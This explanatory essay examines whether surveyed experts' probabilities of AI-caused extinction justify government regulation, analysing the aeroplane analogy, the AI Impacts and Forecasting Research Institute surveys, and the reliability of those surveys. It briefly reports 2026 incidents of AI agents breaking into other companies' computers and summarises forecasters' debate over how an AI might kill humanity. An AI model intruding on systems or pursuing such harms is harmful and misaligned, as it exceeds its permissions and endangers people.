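# Should government regulate a technology because surveyed experts give it a small chance of catastrophe?

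## The argument from a hypothetical dangerous product

If specialists gave an ordinary product, such as a drug or an aeroplane, a few per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, most people would expect government to step in. Advocates of the product analogy conclude that government should do the same for any technology to which specialists give the same odds. The main current example is artificial intelligence (AI). Surveys have asked AI researchers whether their field might end in human extinction, and about half of those who answered one in 2022 put the chance at 10% or more.

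Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, gives a careful version of this argument in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He imagines scientists studying a new technology for a US regulatory agency. They tell the agency's head that deploying it carries a substantial risk of enormous harm to the civilian population. They can't put a precise figure on the risk, but most researchers in the field think the technology is likely to be remarkably dangerous. Tokson asks whether the agency or Congress should regulate it or do nothing because the risk is uncertain, and he thinks only a very radical libertarian would wait for exact numbers. He grants that the 10% figure for AI is the best guess of published experts, not derived from historical or experimental data, but he denies that this gives policymakers a reason to ignore it.

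Tokson's hypothetical gives the regulator somewhat stronger evidence than the surveys do. His imaginary scientists have studied the technology on the regulator's behalf, while survey respondents fill in a questionnaire as individuals. Most of his scientists also believe that great danger is likely, whereas a respondent who writes down 10% believes that the catastrophe probably will not happen. A reader can agree that the regulator should act in Tokson's story and still want a further argument before acting on a 10% chance.

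### The aeroplane question

A blunter version of the argument has spread much more widely. Harari, Harris and Raskin began their New York Times guest essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), by asking whether you would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone aboard. They then cited the 2022 survey and accused AI companies of racing to put all of humanity on that plane. Raskin had already put the question to the NBC presenter Lester Holt in a television segment, *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences*, and Holt answered, "Leave me at the gate!" WilliamKiely's *Transcript* (2023) of the broadcast went online on 23 March, a day before the essay. Harris and Raskin also used the comparison in a talk that their organisation released as a podcast, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), on the same day as the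 essay.

Climate scientists and writers were asking years earlier whether people would board a plane that had a small chance of crashing. In September 2017, the atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan explained why a 5% chance of extreme warming deserved attention by comparing it to a one-in-20 chance that the plane you are about to board will crash. Nobody would get on, he said, "but we are willing to send our children and grandchildren on that plane". Robert Monroe reported the remark for his university in *New Climate Risk Classification Created to Account for Potential “Existential” Threats*. In an undated climate post at Grist, a mechanic is 95% sure that the plane's engines will not fail. It is probably impossible to find out who first thought of the comparison.

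By September 2026 the public was debating the question. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had publicly resigned over the danger, and his colleague Evan Hubinger had put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing such odds before take-off. *I don't want a ticket on AI Airlines!* (2026), a reader's letter in The Salt Lake Tribune, asked the people of Utah whether they would board such a plane.

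### The argument in five steps

Tokson's story and the aeroplane question have the same skeleton:

1. Experts state a probability *p* that a technology will cause a catastrophe.
2. Such a statement is good enough evidence to act on.
3. Given that evidence about an ordinary product, government ought to regulate the product.
4. The technology does not differ from the product in any way that matters.
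5. So government ought to regulate the technology.

Anyone who accepts the first four steps has to accept the fifth, so a critic must find fault with one of the four. The day after the New York Times essay appeared, Noah Giansiracusa (2023) objected that flight safety rests on well-understood physics, mechanics and data, whereas the AI estimates were "just made-up numbers". This objection challenges step 2. It also partly explains why the aeroplane question is persuasive, since readers assume that aircraft engineers have tested the wings. If the engineers were guessing about a type of aircraft that nobody had flown, the 10% figure would lose much of its authority. Most people would probably still refuse to board, but more because the staff were divided and worried than because of the number.

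Tokson's version is less vulnerable here because the scientists in it admit from the start that they cannot quantify the danger. But its first step is vaguer, because it gives no probability *p*.

### Probability, loss and catastrophe

A *stated probability* is the number a respondent writes down, whereas a frequency comes from counting events. For example, Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, uses roughly 100,000 commercial flights a day and about three serious accidents a year to estimate one serious accident per 10 million flights. Nobody can calculate such a frequency for human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes p(doom), the AI world's shorthand for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, as a best guess, and adds that no scientific method exists for determining the odds.

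Writers on regulation draw a related distinction between *risk*, where people know the odds or have estimated them well, and *uncertainty*, where they have done neither. The passenger in the aeroplane question seems to face a risk, while Tokson's agency faces uncertainty. Tokson argues that the agency should act anyway, based on a decision rule meant for uncertainty (choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad).

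*Expected loss* is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A warehouse fire that would cost $2 million and has a 3% chance of happening this year carries an expected loss of $60,000. An expected loss based on a guessed probability can look like one based on recorded events. Michael Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, tells readers to imagine five Dreamliners crashing every day, and describes this as the level of risk that forecasters assign to AI. The figure appears to come from multiplying aviation's roughly 150 deaths a year by 4,000, which gives 600,000 a year, or about 1,640 a day, enough to nearly fill five large airliners. The comparison may be fair as a statement of expected loss, but anyone could check within a week whether five airliners were crashing every day. The AI figure spreads the stated probability of a single event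 before 2100 over the years until then.

Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, divides the harm more finely. He multiplies the probability of a hazard by the value of what lies in its path (the exposure) and by how badly the hazard would damage it (the vulnerability). He complains that "AI" is too loose a name for a hazard. Statements about AI risk repeatedly mention outcomes "similarly bad" to extinction, and he also asks what those could possibly be.

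His complaint bears on the word *catastrophe*. The product analogy needs it to mean harm to a large share of humanity, but the people who supply the numbers use other thresholds. Aviation regulators define a "catastrophic failure" as a fatal malfunction in one aircraft, and the ICCT, a clean-transport research group, gives their limit for flight-critical systems as one in a billion flight hours. Ramanathan and his co-author Yangyang Xu called warming of more than 3°C "catastrophic" and warming above 5°C "unknown", a category in which they thought humanity's survival might be in question. A value of *p* means little without a stated event and period, and the best-known AI figures describe different events. Axios lists Hubinger's figure for extinction within ten years beside the 10–20% that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has given for extinction and the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive,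 Dario Amodei, gives to things going "really, really badly".

### Weak and strong conclusions

The word "regulate" in step 5 covers very different things. The weak conclusion is that government should impose some rule, such as a duty to test a system before release or to disclose dangerous findings. The strong conclusion is that it should order a pause or a ban. The aeroplane question suggests the strong conclusion, because refusing to board is more like banning the flight than requiring a safety test. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

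Yet many who use the analogy ask for much less. Noetel, who uses the example of crashing Dreamliners, calls for mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Tokson supports SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, and calls it a small step in the right direction. The Nation's *Will AI Lead to Human Extinction?* cites the survey and tells leaders to "regulate now". Harari and colleagues take a position in between. They want AI to enter people's lives no faster than cultures can absorb it, and they say the first step is to buy time.

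Their critics often want the same modest rules. The Korea Times' October 2026 editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* denies that experts agree on extinction, but urges the US Congress to require confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities, clarify liability and fund the testing of high-risk models. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor quoted in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, calls the percentages "absolutely unscientific" but does not want governments to do nothing. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* doubts that AI will end civilisation, but holds that hacking and other misuse should prompt "anxiety and regulation".

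The dispute that prompted Tokson's article is partly of this kind. He was answering *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil. Tokson places them among people who say that policymakers should ignore catastrophic AI risks because those risks are uncertain. Their position is narrower. They want policymakers to ignore the *probabilities* and reject restrictions on AI development, but also to adopt policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even a negligible one. So they reject step 2 and the strong conclusion, while Tokson defends step 2 and, for now, a fairly weak conclusion. They still disagree in part, because Tokson wants precautionary duties on developers now, while the computer scientists ask how government could justify a burdensome rule, such as limits on the open release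 of models, to the people who would bear the burden. A reader commenting on the essay found a gap in its test for policies, asking whether a good policy should also hold up if the risk is high, given how unreliable the essay claims the estimates are.

The Korea Times and GZERO Media reach the weak conclusion from recent incidents and ordinary misuse, without using *p*. The product analogy therefore matters mainly when someone wants a burdensome rule that those reasons would not support, and the case for such a rule depends more on the analogy's premises.

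Some proposals are hard to classify as either a testing rule or a ban. The physicist Max Tegmark told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that AI should follow other powerful industries, in which a company must show independent, government-appointed experts that the benefits outweigh the harms. This is a testing rule in form, but if no company could pass the test, it would work as a ban until one did.

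### What the product and the technology must have in common

An analogy supports a conclusion about a second case only if the reasons for that conclusion in the first case also apply to the second. Whether the airplane analogy supports regulating AI therefore depends on why people would refuse to board the plane, and whether those reasons also justify government action on AI.

The aeroplane question is about a private choice, and a person's refusal to take a risk does not by itself justify a law against it. Many adults would never climb a dangerous mountain but would let others do it. Government has a stronger reason to act when the danger falls on people other than those who choose it and profit from it. The case for regulation is therefore stronger than the aeroplane comparison suggests, because nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that reaches everyone, as a passenger can by not boarding.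 Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, describes AI risk as an externality, since the companies running the risk keep the profit while the harm falls on everyone. Ramanathan's mention of children and grandchildren makes the same point about consent. Consent also matters to the opposing argument in the AI Snake Oil essay, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that this principle would rule out a great deal of existing law, and he seems right.

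The case for regulation is also stronger when a catastrophe would be irreversible. A plane crash kills the people on board, but investigators can study the wreckage and help make later aircraft safer. Extinction would leave no one to learn from it, and Price notes that we can't rely on trial and error with novel risks.

Price also offers a real case that comes close to the hypothetical. In January 1986 Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*'s boosters fail. NASA officials pressed for a launch, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers at the agency put it at about 1 in 100. Price says the case differs from AI because Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system whose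 failure they predicted, and institutions with the authority to judge their advice already existed, even if they judged it badly. AI researchers, by contrast, are mostly forecasting systems that nobody has built, and no settled institution weighs their warnings. For Price, the greatest difference is the scale of the loss, seven lives against eight billion, and he concludes that even a very improbable catastrophe of the larger size deserves to be taken seriously. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues against that kind of reasoning, on the grounds that the severity of an outcome tells us little about its probability, and that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against extinction. The two positions conflict only if Price's low bar is used to justify prohibiting a technology rather than investigating its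 dangers.

The comparison also depends on what the product is worth. A passenger who refuses a dangerous flight loses a few hours and takes another plane. A country that refuses a technology may lose medicines and income that it can't replace, and Tokson concedes that regulation could be unjustified if the likely benefits outweigh the harms. In Noetel's survey of 933 Australians, half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. People would probably be much less divided over boarding an aeroplane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

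## What the expert surveys asked and what they found

Step 1 of the product analogy requires a probability, and for AI most people take it from one of a few surveys. The most quoted are by AI Impacts, a research group that has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects and studies long-range forecasts, has surveyed its own panels of specialists and experienced forecasters. The two organisations chose different people, events and deadlines, so their percentages can differ even if the respondents don't disagree.

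### AI Impacts, 2016 to 2023

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2022 wave, which inspired the aeroplane question, had 738 respondents. For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts added four more conferences and journals and wrote to every researcher whose contact details it could find, around 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part and describes them as experts in AI research who may have no particular skill at forecasting.

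AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods puts the 2023 response rate at 15%. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid people to answer. The next section covers whether the other 85% would have answered differently.

The best-known figure comes from a general question. Grace and her colleagues asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 they asked about half of the respondents this question, and 1,321 answered. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reuses the question.

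AI Impacts randomly assigned the other respondents one of two variants. One added a hundred-year deadline, and its median answer was also 5%. The other covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Its median was 10%, although it covered a narrower set of events than the general question.

Every respondent also gave a probability for "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" from advanced AI. The median was 5% in 2023, and AI Impacts says it was the same in 2016.

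The general question behind the 5% figure sets no deadline, so a respondent could be thinking of the next decade or the next thousand years. It also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. A respondent would include a future in which everyone is alive and healthy but has permanently lost any say over what happens, if they thought this as bad as extinction. The answers don't show how much of the 5% is for each outcome, so the figure is not the chance that everyone dies, although people often quote it that way.

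The median is the middle answer, with half of the respondents at or below it. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, so a few very high answers pull it up. If nine researchers write 5% and a tenth writes 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. Something similar happened in 2023, when, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes, the answers ran from 0% to 100%. The median better describes a typical researcher, but a policymaker who had no idea which researcher to believe, and gave them all equal weight, would use the mean. Someone arguing for regulation can therefore honestly quote the mean of 16%, and an opponent the median of 5%.

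The claim that half of AI researchers give catastrophe at least a 10% chance also depends on the question asked. Grace and colleagues found that the share ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Most of these researchers were not predicting doom, but few were confident enough to rule out either a very good or a very bad outcome.

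Who answers a survey matters as much as how the question is worded. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version of the general question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The comparison with the experts is imperfect, because the audience had chosen to come, the question was slightly different, people picked a range instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for two more years. Still, the tenfold difference in the median on nearly the same question shows that a survey result is hard to interpret without knowing who answered.

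### The fourth wave

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, during the public argument over Coxon's resignation. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, gives the fullest press account. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in the same six conferences and journals in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

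The median answer to the general question was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also pooled the 1,489 answers to the general question and its two variants. The pooled mean was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving a chance of at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%. A Czech account, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, also has a median of 10% and rounds the mean to 18%.

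AI researchers seem to have become more worried, but probably only modestly, even though the median doubled in about a year. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answers. If two in every hundred of the pooled answers had been 5% instead of 10%, fewer than half would have been 10% or more, and the median would have been lower. The mean on the general question rose by only about two percentage points.

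The 51% figure best fits the aeroplane question because it lets people say that half of the engineers give a 10% chance of a crash. It represents about 760 people and combines answers to three questions, including the one about loss of control, which had the highest median in 2023. All three questions include disempowerment, which has no equivalent in the aeroplane question because a crash kills everyone on board.

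The answers were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. The respondents had not seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, or the incidents of summer 2026 in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers. Expectations had already been shifting for years. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The general question has no deadline, so these dates help somewhat in judging how soon respondents thought the danger might arrive. But the dates are not very firm, since the answer was 2098 when AI Impacts asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks.

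Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers and these companies now publish less in the venues it searches. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has released video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10%. But Palisade approached people through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are over-represented, so we cannot infer from its interviews what a typical employee thinks.

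The answers about speed may be the most interesting ones for the product analogy. AI Impacts asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. About 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Since 51% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, at least around one respondent in six gave such a chance and still did not choose a slower pace. These people accept step 1 but reject the strong conclusion, that government should order a pause. They may think the benefits are worth the risk, or that a slower pace would not reduce it. However, 72% of all respondents wanted more research on AI safety, so there was wide support for some kind of action.

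### The forecasting tournament of 2022

FRI ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Hadshar, writing with FRI, reports that 80 "superforecasters" and 89 experts took part. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term geopolitical and economic questions. The experts came from several fields, and about 30 of them specialized in AI.

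AI Impacts gets one answer from each person. In the tournament, participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their numbers, over four stages. FRI gave prizes for good written reasons. It could not reward people for being right about 2100, because nobody will know until then, so it rewarded them for predicting what the other participants would say. This gave people a reason to think carefully, but someone who is good at predicting other people's opinions may not be good at forecasting what will happen to humanity.

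FRI defined *extinction* as fewer than 5,000 humans remaining and *catastrophe* as more than 10% of humans dying within five years. Neither definition includes disempowerment. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For catastrophe, the AI experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%.

In the same tournament and for the same deadline, the same AI experts put the chance of nearly everyone dying at 3% and the chance of a tenth of humanity dying at 12%. People who quote different figures may therefore be citing the same group. Either event is terrible enough for the product analogy, but its advocates rarely say which they mean.

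The participants argued mostly about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it could kill so many people. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task, because millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would gain little from pursuing them. Others replied that an AI could use many means, such as engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, and might need to succeed only once. When FRI later told participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Not everyone answered this follow-up, so its starting figures differ slightly from the tournament's. Part of the disagreement was about how fast AI would progress, but most of the gap between the two groups remained.

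The tournament ended on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its results are now mainly of historical interest, and FRI has since asked a newer panel a similar question.

### The 2026 panel, on risks and on benefits

Every few weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to a group of AI experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Superforecasters and members of the public also answer them. Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophe. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* again defines the event by a death toll, with AI directly causing the deaths of over a tenth of the world's population within five years.

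FRI asked for the probability of a catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it equals or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gives a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates if it is rapid.

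The 2% and the 10% each assume one of the scenarios, so neither is the panel's overall estimate. Getting an overall estimate requires deciding how likely each scenario is. For example, someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance, ignoring everything in between, would arrive at about 4% by 2100. A newspaper that reports only the 10% is assuming rapid progress without telling its readers.

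Wave 9 also covered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about this event, so the low probabilities of extinction they gave in 2022 don't show that they generally think AI is safe. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters most often expected such harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

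The reasons some forecasters gave make these numbers harder to use in deciding whether to regulate. Several thought a catastrophe on this scale unlikely because smaller disasters would come first and push governments into protective measures. Some participants in the 2022 tournament had also argued that regulation would succeed in reducing the risk. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance because they expect governments to act would presumably give a higher figure if told that governments would do nothing, so such a 2% is not evidence that regulation is unnecessary. FRI's panel does expect some action, since the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

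A survey question can state what experts should assume about efforts to reduce the risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from each listed AI risk would be over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumed that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to deal with the risks. The researchers recruited technical specialists and people with experience or publications in AI governance, and let people nominate colleagues or themselves. Of the 826 experts they could trace to a direct invitation or a colleague's nomination, 20% completed the survey.

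LEAP's next wave, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports results for the same kinds of scenario. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median expert also expects US life expectancy, now 79 years, to reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Rich economies, which have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, would grow by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid.

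The forecasters were less hopeful about life satisfaction. In most scenarios, they expected the world average to rise only from 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. Many also doubted that the gains would be shared evenly, and the median expert expected growth in developing countries to stay near 6% even with rapid AI progress. FRI also asked the forecasters to predict how much money American chatbot users would want, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median prediction was about $450 for 2026, and $1,500 for 2030 if progress is rapid.

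In the rapid-progress scenario, the panel's median forecast of American life expectancy is 95 years, and the panel also gives a 10% chance that a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity. These forecasts are compatible because a median describes a middling outcome, and a catastrophe with a 10% chance is well outside the middle. Together they imply that rapid progress would probably make people healthier and richer but might kill hundreds of millions of them.

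### Worries and probabilities

In a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question, according to Portfolio. This seems at first to contradict the AI Impacts results. Critics of the extinction debate can argue that those results are an artefact, because if half of AI researchers really thought there was at least a 10% chance of such a disaster, more than 3% would name it as their main concern.

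The London and AI Impacts results don't necessarily conflict, because each person can name only one chief worry. Suppose a researcher is almost certain that AI will fill the next election with fake videos, and also thinks there is a 10% chance that it will eventually cause human extinction. She may well name fake videos as her chief worry, because they already exist and she expects more next year. She would then belong to both the 97% in the London survey and the 51% in the AI Impacts survey, without having changed her mind or contradicted herself.

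Conversely, someone who gives extinction only a 1% chance may name it as their chief worry because it would be so much worse than anything else. So we can't infer the highest or lowest probability that researchers would give from the 3%.

In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts also asked respondents about their worries. 83% said that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals, although the respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10%.

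In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, 4% against 2.13%. Yet when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the various risks, they gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded compared with nuclear risk. A risk's priority depends on how much other people are already doing about it, as well as on how likely and how bad the event is.

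AI Impacts criticizes the London survey, which it calls O'Donovan after the lead author. It says that only 4% of those invited responded and that the researchers excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. AI Impacts is defending its own work, but even a perfect survey of worries would not produce a probability.

The product analogy depends on the probability of catastrophe, not on what people worry about most. Airline passengers probably worry more about delays and lost luggage than about engine failure, and no regulator would stop inspecting engines for that reason. The 3% is therefore a poor objection to step 1. It is a much better objection to the idea, encouraged by headlines about the 51%, that AI researchers are mainly worried about extinction. It also matters to a legislature that has time for only one AI bill this year, because most of these researchers would apparently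 want that bill to deal with something else.

In other surveys, experts rate plausibility in words instead of ranking risks or giving a number. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Nobody can convert "somewhat plausible" into a value of *p*. The researchers were also judging whether there would be a major *risk*, which can exist for years without causing a disaster.

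The table below gives the medians from the surveys that asked for a probability. The last column shows whether respondents could count permanent disempowerment as well as death.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Event | Median | Includes disempowerment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, first wave | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 2016 | "Extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction; no deadline | 5% | Not mentioned, but not ruled out |
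| AI researchers, second wave | 738 authors at the same two conferences | 2022 | Extinction or similar, in several wordings | At least 5% | In some wordings |
| AI researchers, third wave, general question | 1,321 authors at six conferences and journals | October 2023 | Extinction or similar; no deadline | 5% | Yes |
| AI researchers, third wave, hundred-year question | About a quarter of the 2,778 respondents | October 2023 | Extinction or similar within 100 years | 5% | Yes |
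| AI researchers, third wave, loss-of-control question | About a quarter of the 2,778 respondents | October 2023 | Extinction or similar because people cannot control AI | 10% | Yes |
| AI researchers, fourth wave, general question | Authors at the same six conferences and journals | December 2024 | Extinction or similar; no deadline | 10% | Yes |
| Persuasion Tournament | AI experts | June–October 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 3% | No |
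| Persuasion Tournament | Superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.38% | No |
| Persuasion Tournament | AI experts | June–October 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 12% | No |
| Persuasion Tournament | Superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | No |
| LEAP Wave 9, slow progress | AI experts | May–June 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2% | No |
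| LEAP Wave 9, rapid progress | AI experts | May–June 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 10% | No |

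## How much weight a surveyed probability can bear

Step 2 of the product analogy assumes that a stated probability is good enough evidence to act on. There are two reasons to doubt this. A survey may misreport what researchers believe, because the wrong people answered, the wording steered them, or they wrote a number that doesn't match their opinion. Even if the survey reports their beliefs correctly, those beliefs may be guesses. In the AI surveys, misreporting seems to be a less serious problem than critics suppose, while guesswork seems to be more serious than people who quote the 5% usually admit.

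### The researchers who did not answer

In 2023, 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its survey did not take part. If all of them would have answered 0%, the median for everyone invited would be 0%, whatever the other 15% wrote. The responses alone therefore put no limit on how misleading the reported median of 5% could be. Any case for trusting it depends on knowing why most of those invited did not respond.

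Two researchers who did not take the survey explained why in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she rarely answers emails from strangers asking her to do more work. Refusals like Dietterich's push the survey's median up, but refusals like Mitchell's may not affect it unless busy senior people hold different views from their juniors.

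Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gives some evidence about objectors in her FAQ for AI Impacts. She reports that about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Suppose they were all sceptics who would have answered 0%. Of every 100 people who looked, 15 would then be at zero, and the median would be about the 35th-lowest of the 85 actual answers, which is roughly the 41st percentile of respondents. Grace says the answer at the 45th percentile was still 5%, so the median would probably not fall far. This calculation leaves out people who guessed the topic from the invitation and never opened the survey. But the invitation didn't mention risk, and when Grace varied the logos on it in 2022, the response rate didn't change systematically.

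Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to answer. Grace thinks this is probably true of people who work on AI safety, but there aren't many of them. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This is her best evidence, since people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote it. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to take part, and those who did gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so a perfectly representative survey might have produced a slightly higher figure. Non-response could plausibly have moved the median by a few percentage points, but it seems unlikely to have raised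 it tenfold.

A small panel can have the same problem. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noticed in the full report on the 2022 tournament that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Willingness to debate existential risk with strangers for four months is much more unusual than willingness to fill in a survey.

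### What people mean by 5%

Dietterich also objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. That is a fair complaint about those questions, but the ones about extinction or disempowerment did not require that assumption. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who regretted taking part, told Scientific American that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how it would come about. Respondents who have to imagine the mechanism may well give different answers from those who have just read a detailed story, and nobody knows which answers would be better.

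AI Impacts tests the wording of its survey questions by having people think aloud as they answer. In 2023 it used four versions of the catastrophe question, and the median answers differed by at most a factor of two, but it asked for a percentage each time.

In research published in 2023, Ezra Karger and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried another format. They first asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and the median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including the 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails and the 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, lower than before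 by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency of people who are uncertain to stay close to a number they already have in mind. Examples such as lightning strikes may pull answers down, but asking for a percentage may also pull them up, because people seldom use percentages below 1. Karger and his colleagues changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from their result which mattered more.

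The experiment shows that most of these graduates had no stable probability in mind for a survey to record. It doesn't show that the low answers were better. A typical mammal species lasts very roughly a million years, which implies about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out in any 77-year period. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but 1 in 15 million is over a thousand times lower, and it is supposed to include the risks from nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI.

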